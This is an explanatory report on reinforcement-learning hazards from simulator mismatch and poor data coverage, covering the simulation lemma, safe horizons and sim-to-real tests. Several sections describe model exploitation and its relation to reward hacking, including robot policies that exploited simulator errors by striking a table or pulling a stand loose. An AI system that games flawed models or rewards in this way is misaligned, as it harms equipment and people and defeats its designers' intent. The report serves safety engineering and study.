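# Hazards from model mismatch and inadequate policies in reinforcement learning, and how design removes or reduces them

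## What counts as a hazard in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers have applied the method to driving, robotics, health care and finance, where a badly chosen action can wreck equipment or lose a lot of money, as Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues point out in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

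The best-known hazard in reinforcement learning is a reward that favors the wrong behavior. But a system can also act dangerously when its reward is correct. It may have learned in a simulator that differs from the real environment, a fault known as model mismatch. Or its training may have covered too few of the situations it later meets, which leaves it with an inadequate policy, a learned rule for acting that chooses badly in some of those situations. Designers can do a good deal about both faults before deployment, but most of their measures only make accidents rarer, and they rely on assumptions that may fail.

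### The learning loop

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, trained a policy to fly a small drone through a forest and deliver a package. At each step, the policy receives sensor readings and outputs a command, the drone moves, and the policy receives a reward. Over 20 million steps, training adjusted the weights of a neural network to increase the reward. Nobody wrote a rule for steering round a tree, so any such rule is in the network's weights, which is a large part of why safety engineers find these systems hard to check.

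The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- the states s, each a description of the situation at one moment (position, speed, wind, nearby trees);
- the actions a open to the system;
- the transition model P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ when the system takes action a in state s;
- the reward r(s, a);
- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

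A Markov decision process (MDP) assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real tasks satisfy this assumption approximately at best. Sensors miss part of the situation, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues remark that in most practical domains an MDP does not capture all of the real world.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A run under a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

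G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G]. The weights on successive rewards, 1, γ, γ², …, add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon and is roughly how many steps ahead matter, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The choice of γ affects safety because, at γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its full weight.

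Many designers keep a second set of books for harm. A safety cost c(s, a) might be 1 whenever the drone passes too close to a tree and 0 otherwise, and the cost return is the same discounted sum taken over costs:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

If harm appears only as negative reward, enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. Constrained MDPs add up harm separately from reward, so the designer can set a limit on it.

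Both expected values depend on P as well as on π, since P determines which states follow from which actions. Designers seldom know P, so they approximate it by building a simulator or fitting a model to recorded data. The optimisation then finds a policy that does well under this approximation, P̂, but may not do well under P.

### A robot and a ledge

A robot has to cross a site by one of two routes. The long route always earns a return of 8. The ledge route earns 10 if the robot completes it and −100 if the robot falls. The probability of a fall is P̂(fall | start, ledge) = 0.01 in the simulator and P(fall | start, ledge) = 0.05 in reality.

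The three returns are totals for the whole run, so they need no further discounting. When the example needs a safety cost, it is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, so a route's expected safety cost is its probability of a fall. The only error in the example is in one probability. The reward is correct by assumption, meaning that the designers do regard a fall as that bad and the shortcut as worth 2 more than the long way round.

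### Hazards, unsafe actions and risk

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis in safety engineering, defines a loss as anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as death, injury, damage or a failed mission. A hazard is a state or set of conditions of the system that will lead to a loss if the environment is unfavourable enough. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town. The release is the thing to prevent because the designer can control it, unlike the wind. An aircraft in flight, however, is not in a hazardous state merely because it could crash, since aircraft are meant to fly.

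Other definitions are looser. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an accident. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, define it as a potential source of harm, such as the high-pressure gas in a canister. The gas is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. A stronger wall or a release valve lowers the chance that the hazard leads to the accident. Leveson and Thomas would probably not count gas at its normal pressure as a hazard, because the canister exists to hold it, but they would count pressure beyond what the wall can bear. The definitions differ mostly in which conditions they count as hazards. In all of them the hazard comes before the harm, so the designer has something to act on.

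Senczyszyn and colleagues listed three hazards for the forest drone: passing closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. For the robot on the ledge, the hazard is a state such as having a wheel over the edge. The fall is the accident, and the loss is a wrecked robot or an injured person below.

An unsafe action is one that, in its context, leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brake command, which is necessary after landing and dangerous during take-off. An action can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or applies it for too short or too long a time. In an MDP, "unsafe" therefore describes a state-action pair (s, a), not an action alone. A search for unsafe actions has to cover states too, and a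 neural network outputs an action for any state it is given, including states that did not occur in training.

Leveson and Thomas add that the context must be the actual state, not the controller's model of it. An incorrect model is a cause of the unsafe action and goes in a separate column. They also intend the analysis to consider the worst case, so stepping onto the ledge counts as an unsafe action whether the chance of a fall is 5% or 1%.

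The probability of the fall is part of the risk, which the Department of Defense defines as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Its severity scale runs from negligible to catastrophic, a category that includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) uses the definition from decision theory, in which risk is the expected cost of the outcome. Calculating an expected cost requires probabilities, so the paper also considers epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of those probabilities that more knowledge could in principle remove. It defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes costly enough to count as harm.

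Some decision theorists reject this distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of ignorance. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the best argument for keeping it. Suppose a shipbuilder plans an unsinkable ship and calculates that the chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer still puts in the lifeboats, because the calculation might be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own errors. The same problem arises at the ledge. Inside the simulator, 1% is an ordinary risk, and the designers can average over a million simulated crossings without learning anything about the missing four percentage points.

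Probabilities are even harder to estimate for software. The Department of Defense has engineers assess software by severity and by how much control it has, rather than by severity and probability alone, because past data cannot supply the failure rate of a particular software function. The top category covers software that controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of detecting a problem and intervening safely before a mishap. A learned policy that steers between trees at speed would probably belong in this category.

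Villalobos-Arias and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that the field had no general definition of "risk". The word could refer to randomness in the environment, error states or a cost function. They propose to separate domain risk, where chance can make the same action turn out worse, from exploration risk, where the bad outcome lies in a part of the environment that the learner does not yet know well. Enough knowledge removes exploration risk but not domain risk. For example, a robot that knows it has a 5% chance of falling each time it crosses a ledge will still fall, on average, once in twenty crossings if it keeps taking that route.

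### Where unsafe actions come from

An unsafe action usually results from a wrong reward, a wrong model of the environment, or a policy trained on too little of the environment. The reward is at fault if the harmful behaviour would persist even with the true transition model and unlimited training. Otherwise, the fault lies in the model or the training. This report covers model mismatch and inadequate policies, not wrong rewards, which have a large literature of their own.

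*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, by where in the process things went wrong. It illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. With a wrong objective, the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker, or covers up a mess to avoid seeing it. With a correct objective that is impractical to check often, it has to guess whether a stray object is rubbish or somebody's phone. With a correct objective but poor training data, or a model too limited to represent the task, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, or carries habits from one kind of building into another where they are dangerous. It might also meet an office pet for the first time and try to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues stressed that systems in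 unfamiliar conditions often perform badly while registering high confidence, so their confidence gives no warning of the failure.

The 2016 paper puts model mismatch and inadequate policies under one heading, a correct objective with poor data or a limited model, and does not separate them. Varshney and Alemzadeh, writing about machine learning in general, come closer to separating them. One of their cases is the statistical form of model mismatch, in which the training examples come from a different distribution from the one the system will face. Another is the statistical form of poor coverage, in which the examples come from the right distribution but some regions are so improbable that hardly any examples fall there. What the system does in those regions then depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies (its inductive bias), because there are too few data to correct them.

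In control engineering, Leveson and Thomas similarly distinguish an inadequate process model, which is a false picture of the controlled system, from an inadequate control algorithm, which is a bad rule for choosing actions. In one of their examples, the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the brake controller's model wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped and braking does not begin. In another, the crew receive a correct fault warning but leave the faulty unit on because their procedures did not include turning it off.

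The parallel with a brake controller is useful but not exact. The controller contains an explicit model that an engineer can inspect. Many learned policies contain no such model. They were trained in a simulator, and its errors are now part of the policy. Someone who examined the finished network could not easily tell whether a bad choice came from those errors or from too little training.

A single failure can also have several causes at once. Senczyszyn and colleagues consider a drone that lands badly in wind. The simulator may have modelled the wind wrongly, strong wind may have come up too rarely in training, or the reward may not have penalised a hard touchdown. They suggest varying the wind more, increasing its strength gradually and penalising fast landings, which together address more than one of these causes. Combining remedies is sensible in practice, but it is still useful to distinguish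 the causes because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a better landing penalty does not correct a wrong wind model.

A more recent classification, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), divides the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Unsafe actions caused by an inaccurate model of the environment fit best under mistakes. Limited training coverage also appears under misalignment, because a model trained with good feedback may still behave poorly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

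### Eliminating a hazard and reducing it

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and grouped them into four strategies: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied these strategies to machine learning, and Varshney and Alemzadeh developed them further.

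Inherently safe design leaves the hazard out of the system. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an airship, which can burn if it is filled with hydrogen. Using a different gas removes that hazard. An apparatus that keeps the hydrogen from igniting is also a safety measure, but the hydrogen is still on board. For machine learning, they propose using models that people can read and excluding input features that have no causal connection with the outcome. This is weaker than changing the gas, because a readable model only gives a person the chance to notice a harmful pattern and remove it, and the person may miss it.

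Safety reserves are margins used in structural engineering, such as building a bridge to bear twice its heaviest expected load. To apply the idea in machine learning, the designer first identifies an unknown, θ, such as the distribution of cases in use. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of a learned rule h when θ is the truth, and R*(θ) the expected loss of the best rule available to someone who knew θ. The designer then chooses h to minimize the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all θ considered possible. This limits the excess loss only for those values of θ.

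A system with safe fail remains safe when it stops working as intended, like a train that halts when the driver lets go of the handle. A classifier can have a reject option, which passes doubtful cases to a person. Doubt is usually measured by how close a case lies to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this distance means very little where there were no training examples, so the reject option may fail to trigger where it should. In reinforcement learning, a system often can't just stop and wait for a person. A drone in mid-air, for example, needs a safe fallback and a safe way to switch to it. Bragg and Habli treat the safety of that switch as a separate claim that designers must support with evidence.

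Procedural safeguards lie outside the core of the system: audits, operator training, posted warnings. They depend on people following them.

Elimination makes a hazard impossible, and reduction makes it rarer or less severe. The Department of Defense's probability scale goes down to "improbable", generally less than one in a million, and has a separate level below that, "eliminated", for hazards that are no longer present. Instruction, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level. Designers must try elimination first, then changes that reduce the risk, then protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The current version of the standard, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still aims to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk of the rest.

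The department meant training for people, but the same reasoning applies to training policies. A robot that has learned to avoid a ledge can still go over it, while a wall that the robot cannot climb removes that possibility.

Inherently safe design can reduce a hazard without eliminating it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts shrinking a hazard until its consequences are tolerable as an "inherent" measure, and Hansson likewise includes running a chemical reaction at lower temperature and pressure. Such reductions are often very effective. Eliminating a hazard removes only that hazard, and only while the design's assumptions hold. An airship without hydrogen can still come down in a storm. A wall prevents falls only from the ledge it blocks and only while it stands, and other ledges may be missing from the map.

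This report also distinguishes design-time measures from run-time measures. Design-time measures are decisions made before deployment, such as those about the objective, training, architecture and testing. Run-time measures are monitoring and intervention while the system is in use. Some components fit both descriptions. A release valve, for example, acts during operation, but an engineer chose and sized it beforehand. This report classifies such components by when the decision was made, so a built-in override is a design-time measure, while monitoring by an operator is a run-time measure.

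Bragg and Habli doubt that design-time measures are enough on their own. Traditional safety arguments depend on predictions about how a system will behave, and learning may make those predictions wrong, so they want monitoring that detects drift towards an unsafe state. Their argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after deployment. It applies only in part to a policy frozen before release, though the policy's environment can still change. They also warn that too many constraints may, under certain conditions, make a system less safe. For example, a robot that is not allowed to use the ledge would be trapped if the long route were on fire.

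## How errors in the model lead to unsafe actions

### One wrong probability

Let p be the probability that the robot falls if it takes the ledge. The expected return of the ledge route is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p, and the long route returns 8, so the routes break even at p = 2/110, or about 1.8%. In the simulator, p is 0.01 and the ledge route is worth 8.9, so training there produces a policy that takes the ledge. In reality, p is 0.05 and the ledge route is worth only 4.5.

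The simulator is wrong by four percentage points, but an error of that size does not always lead to an unsafe action. If the simulator put the chance of a fall at 4% and the real chance were 8%, the ledge would be worth 5.6 in the simulator and 1.2 in reality, and the robot would take the long route either way. If the simulator had 5% and reality 1%, the robot would take the long route unnecessarily and lose 0.9 of return, but it would not fall. The error leads to an unsafe action only when it makes the dangerous option appear better than the safe one. A designer cannot tell whether it does so from the model's average accuracy alone.

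How easy the error is to correct depends on how the system uses the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, distinguishes planning with a model from learning inside one. A planner uses the model to make each decision, so a better model improves the next decision. A policy trained inside the model may not use it after training, in which case correcting the fall probability doesn't change the robot's behavior until someone retrains the policy.

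### The simulation lemma

The ledge example involves a single decision, but over a long run the model predicts every step, and its errors add up. In 2002, in work on exploration, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the standard bound on the total error, now called the simulation lemma.

Let Ĵ(π) be a policy's expected return under the approximate model P̂, as J(π) is under the true model P. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, P and P̂ differ by at most δ in total variation distance, which is the most they can disagree about the probability of any event. (At the ledge, δ is 0.04.) When the reward is correct, the version that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) give in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* comes to

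|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

for every policy π.

The lemma follows from comparing the two models over one step. They give the same reward and place at most a share δ of the next-state probability differently. The return from the next state onwards is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this difference changes the estimate by at most γδ/(1 − γ). The same reasoning applies to each later step, discounted by another γ each time. If Δ is the largest possible error, then Δ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears twice in the bound because a longer horizon means more steps at which the model can be wrong and more future reward affected by each error.

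With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a maximum of 100, which is too loose to be of much use. If δ then rises to 0.02, the bound is 198, which exceeds the maximum return.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the source of the excess. The recursion lets another δ of probability go wrong at each step as if none had gone wrong before, and after enough steps the total is more than all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the two models still agree. It is at least 1 − δ after one step and at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, so it shrinks but never turns negative. Only the reward outside the overlap can differ, which gives

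|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.01, the worst error is 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. Making the horizon ten times longer raises it from 8% of the maximum return to 50%.

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed two models that reach it. In one, the system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a probability δ at each step of falling into an inescapable state that gives no reward. The difference between the two models resembles a missed hazard. If a simulator leaves out a 1% chance per step of an irrecoverable fall, then at γ = 0.99 it predicts a return of 100 when the true return is about 50.

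The lemma compares one policy under two models. A designer also wants to know how much return is lost by choosing the policy that is best under P̂. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most the error on the truly best policy plus the error on the chosen one, and so at most twice the bound. In the ledge example, the simulator's error is zero for the long route and 4.4 for the ledge, so the loss can be at most 4.4, and the actual loss is 3.5.

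The guarantee depends on δ, the largest model error over all states and actions, which nobody measures for a real robot. Training gives an average error over the recorded data. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that uses this average, but it has an extra term that grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, so the guarantee weakens as training changes the policy.

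### Why long rollouts go wrong

A rollout is a run simulated inside the model. Long rollouts in learned models have a reputation for inaccuracy, which Luo and colleagues attribute to compounding errors, since each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. They say this is why some researchers use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. A model can avoid using its own predictions as input by predicting several steps at once, but this is harder than predicting one step.

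In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) thinks that compounding errors are blamed too much for the poor performance of learned models. He argues that almost every method that learns from single steps, with or without a model, has an error that grows at least linearly with the horizon, so this growth cannot explain why models in particular do badly. Luo and colleagues describe the error as quadratic in the horizon and Jiang describes it as linear, but the two descriptions agree because Jiang measures the error relative to the maximum return, which itself grows with the horizon.

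Jiang suspects that the training loss is the problem. The lemma requires a small total variation distance, but researchers often train a network to output one predicted next state and minimise its squared distance from the actual one. If the true next state is certain and the network always puts the robot a centimetre too far to the left, the prediction is very close, but the two distributions do not overlap, so δ = 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing. Jiang cites earlier evidence that models trained on raw pixels generate images that the real system could never produce.

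Such models do sometimes work, which Jiang tentatively attributes to smoothness. If the values of nearby states differ by at most L times the distance between them in centimetres, then a prediction error of one centimetre changes the estimated value by at most L. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds a tighter bound on the error in return when the learned dynamics, the learned reward and the policy respond less sharply to small changes. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption in the middle of a field, but it fails at the edge of a ledge, where one centimetre can separate a completed crossing from a fall. A model with a small average error may therefore perform worst where errors are most dangerous.

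*PrimeSim* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's errors accumulate and that a change in training can reduce the accumulation. It describes a world model, a network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record in response to a series of commands. The developers trained one version of the model to continue from its own output within short clips, and another to do so over complete episodes. In rollouts lasting one to two minutes, image quality fell by 18.3 decibels between the first stretch of video and the last with the short-clip version, and by 8.4 decibels, less than half as much, with the full-episode version. However, image quality doesn't measure return, and a sharp picture may still show the wrong outcome.

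Both explanations are probably right, since the error in a single step sets the scale of the total error and the horizon multiplies it. Short rollouts are the easier remedy, but Wang and colleagues point out that they leave out any consequence beyond the last simulated step. Training a policy on ten-step rollouts doesn't account for a crash at step 50 unless a separate estimate of long-term value includes it.

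### Model exploitation

The simulation lemma treats all policies alike, but training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The estimate is Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π), where e(π) is the model's error on that policy. A policy can have the highest estimate because it is good or because e(π) is large and positive, and the estimate alone does not show which.

Suppose that a thousand policies all have a true return of 8, and that the errors in the model's estimates are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 11.2, even though the model is right on average. With only ten policies it would be about 9.5, so searching more policies makes the highest estimate less reliable. Real policies differ in quality, which weakens the effect. But similar policies also have similar errors, so training that improves a policy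 in small steps can move toward policies that the model overestimates more and more.

When a policy is optimised against a model, it tends to exploit the model errors that raise its score. Researchers call this model exploitation. It requires no intention, and the policy need not even contain a representation of the model. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) ranks it as a more severe risk than ordinary prediction error, because ordinary errors are not selected for raising the score.

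*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) counts 9,216 evaluations of the learned model for each action that a standard planner chooses. Some of those evaluations involve states and actions outside the training data, where the model can only extrapolate. Spieler and Behnke's planner makes 15 evaluations per action and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, a simple form of pessimism. Wang and colleagues note that a model's uncertainty estimates may be accurate on average but still overconfident about the plans that score highest, which are the ones the system carries out.

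A model can also become less accurate simply because the policy changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares a fixed world model with one that its developers kept updating while a policy trained in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment. The fixed model exactly predicted the results of 81% of the policy's actions early in training and 68% later on, while the updated model stayed between 84% and 86%. The fixed model also predicted only about half of the steps that ended an episode, compared with roughly three-quarters for the updated one. Accuracy measured before training was therefore out of date by the end. This doesn't prove that the policy exploited the model's errors, since it may just have reached new situations as it learned.

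### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a precise definition. Two transition models P and P̂ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

So π is better under one model and π′ is better under the other. In the ledge example, π is the long route and π′ is the ledge route. The long route has a return of 8 in both reality and the simulator, while the ledge route has a return of 4.5 in reality and 8.9 in the simulator. Exploitability depends only on how the models rank the policies, so a model that overestimated every return by the same amount would be inaccurate but not exploitable.

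The paper's main theorem is that two models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy has the same return under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. A policy here is a list of action probabilities, and a set contains an open subset if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in those probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies, the set of policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, however narrow, and the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The reversals therefore also occur among policies good enough to use.

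The proof uses the fact that expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and so varies smoothly with them. At any policy, the gradient of a model's return is the direction of change that raises that return fastest. Unless the gradients of J and Ĵ point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step forwards and a small step back along that direction then give two policies that J and Ĵ rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, the gradients must point the same way throughout the open subset. Because both returns are ratios of polynomials, the agreement then extends to all policies, which makes the two models equivalent.

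In the ledge example, let θ be the probability that the policy takes the ledge route. The expected return is 8 + 0.9θ in the simulator and 8 − 3.5θ in reality, so the simulator ranks any two policies with different θ in the wrong order. If the fall probabilities in the simulator and in reality had both been below 1.8%, both returns would have risen with θ, and the simulator would have ranked every policy correctly despite its error. This can easily happen when the policy has only one parameter. With thousands of states, the gradients have thousands of components, and a wrong model would have to keep all of them in the right proportions at every policy to rank the policies correctly.

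The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, which compares two reward functions under a fixed transition model. Their proof does not apply here, because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, and rewards can be any numbers while probabilities must add up to 1. The 2026 theorem covers both cases. The paper also shows that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, because some wrong reward would reverse the ranking of the same two policies in the true environment. Not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. If the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, the transition model makes no difference and cannot be exploited, but a wrong reward can still do harm. An engineer watching the robot walk onto the ledge could not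 tell from that behaviour alone whether the simulator or the reward was at fault.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a finite set of policies always allows some imperfect reward that is neither equivalent to the true one nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim about transition models. In that example, every possible transition model ranks the task's three policies in the same order, so exploitation cannot occur. It is still unknown whether some simple condition rules out exploitation on finite sets.

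The theorem guarantees only that some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under the two models. The difference in score might be tiny, training might never come near either policy, and the best policy could still be the same under both models. The results also cover only tasks with finitely many states and actions, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

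### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if some π beats π′ by more than ε under one of them and loses to it by more than ε under the other. Adding these two gaps shows that the models must disagree by more than ε about the return of at least one of the two policies. If the bound of Lobel and Parr is no larger than ε, that cannot happen. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives

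H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For any set of policies, no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most H. The paper calls H the safe horizon.

Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, so a tolerance of ε = 1 is the most a policy can earn in one step. With a model error of δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps, so a model a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times longer. A rougher rule, that the horizon should stay below √(ε/δ), gives 10 and 100 steps. The full formula is exact for the worst case, since for any longer horizon, some pairs of models break the tolerance. With δ = 0.01 and the common discount factor γ = 0.99, the reversal can equal up to 50 steps of full reward.

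These figures overstate the guarantee for rare disasters, because the tolerance scales with the range of the rewards and a large accident penalty widens that range. At the ledge, outcomes run from −100 for a fall to 10 for a clean crossing, so a tolerance of 1 on the standard scale is 110 points, the whole difference between the two. To keep reversals below one point, ε has to be 1/110, and with δ = 0.01 the safe horizon drops to about 1.6 steps.

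Requiring both gaps to exceed the tolerance can also exclude dangerous cases. The ledge route scores 0.9 points higher in the simulator but 3.5 points lower in reality, so a designer who tolerated one point would not count this as exploitation, even though the robot falls once in twenty crossings. Within the safe horizon, the bound also limits the real loss, but to 2ε rather than ε.

In the formula, δ is the largest error anywhere in the model. By Jiang's argument, a network that outputs a single predicted state may have a δ close to 1, which limits the safe horizon at ε = 1 to two steps. People plan further ahead with such networks and still get good results, presumably because their tasks are smooth enough. The formula is useful for showing how accuracy and horizon trade off, but much less useful for certifying a particular robot.

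### Policies that failed outside the simulator

A robot simulator can be inaccurate even when nothing has been optimised against it. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) reports tests of the same policies in simulation and on a real robot arm. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the paired trials with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. This was partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place. Comparisons between policies in simulation still held in reality. By the definition above, this is inaccuracy with little or no exploitation.

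Optimising in the simulator can change this. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) started with policies trained on human demonstrations to control a robot hand in eight tasks, such as grasping a bottle or screwing in a light bulb. They then improved the policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, without constraining the new behaviour to stay close to the old. The table gives the success rates.

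| Task | Policy | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | From demonstrations | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Average of eight tasks | After unrestricted training | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Grasping a bottle | From demonstrations | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Grasping a bottle | After unrestricted training | 83.8% | 50.0% |

The policies' ranking reverses between the simulated and real tests, as in the definition of exploitation. The averages are not perfectly comparable, because in several tasks the simulated tests used a wider range of starting positions than the real ones. The bottle task used the same range in both, and there the policy's successes in 24 real attempts fell from 22 to 12 after training. The simulator overrated the behaviour that training found in it, but it was not generally optimistic, since it badly underrated the original policies.

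Some of that behaviour was dangerous. In a task where the hand had to push a ball into a goal, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked because of how the simulator handled contact. In the light bulb task, it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. Real-world success in the ball task rose slightly, from 13.3% to 20%, so anyone looking only at success rates would have missed the hazard.

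The simulator had varied the objects' positions and physical properties during training (domain randomisation), but this did not prevent the failures. Yu and colleagues got better results by keeping the training close to actions that the original policy could already produce, which brought average success on the robot to 89.9%. Since the simulator and the tasks were the same, the poor result of unrestricted training came from the simulator's errors combined with a search that was free to exploit them.

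Policies with similarly high scores in simulation can also perform very differently on a real robot. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies averaged 94.7% in simulation with hardly any spread, but their success on the real robot varied widely. Choosing among them by simulated score would have been little better than choosing at random.

Learned world models can cause a similar problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes "hallucinated success", in which errors build up over a long rollout until the generated video shows a completed task, even though the same actions would have failed in reality. Reinforcement learning then rewards those actions. To reduce the problem, *WoVR* starts rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, so that errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate.

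Many policies do transfer. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) compares 210 simulated trials of a boat that collects floating waste with 210 matching trials on the water. The boat reached every goal in 23 of the 28 sets of trials, and nearly all the exceptions occurred when the thrusters behaved differently than in training. For learned world models, *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success in the model and success on a real robot, though over only six combinations of task and policy. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) found that training in any of seven world models improved the starting policy on simulated tasks, but less than training in the original simulator did. On a real robot lifting a bottle, two of the trained policies got 25% and 30% of the way through the task, compared with 10% for the starting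 policy.

*PrimeSim* trained a policy entirely inside a world model, then tested it in a conventional physics simulator not used in training. The success rate in the simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and the world model's estimates rose similarly, from 60.1% to 71.9%. So a policy that improves inside an imperfect model need not get worse outside it. However, training lasted only 200 steps, and the test was in another simulator rather than on a robot.

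## How poor coverage leaves a policy inadequate

The simulator gave the wrong probability of a fall at the ledge, but a training set may also contain no information about the ledge. Suppose the designers give up the simulator and train the robot on a log of earlier crossings that human operators recorded. This is offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed record without trying anything new. It appeals to designers in driving and health care, where trial and error could hurt someone, but the learner cannot collect data that the record lacks.

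### Measuring coverage

Coverage compares two distributions over state-action pairs. One is μ(s, a), the share of the data in which the system took action a in state s. The other is the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of its time that policy π spends on the same pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The concentrability coefficient, written κ here, is the largest ratio between them over all states and actions. The definition in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) comes to

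κ(π) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If κ is large, the policy relies on some action that the data barely include. Suppose the log has 1,000 crossings, 990 by the long route and 10 by the ledge. Then κ is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, for a policy that always takes the long route, and 1/0.01, or 100, for one that always takes the ledge. For judging the ledge policy, the whole log is only about as useful as ten ledge crossings. If no operator ever took the ledge, κ for that policy would be infinite.

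The coefficient also bounds a model's average error on a new policy, which can be up to κ times its average error on the data. A model with an average error of 0.001 on the log could therefore have an average error of 0.1 on the ledge policy. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind in *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) and point out that no finite factor holds in general unless the ratio is bounded.

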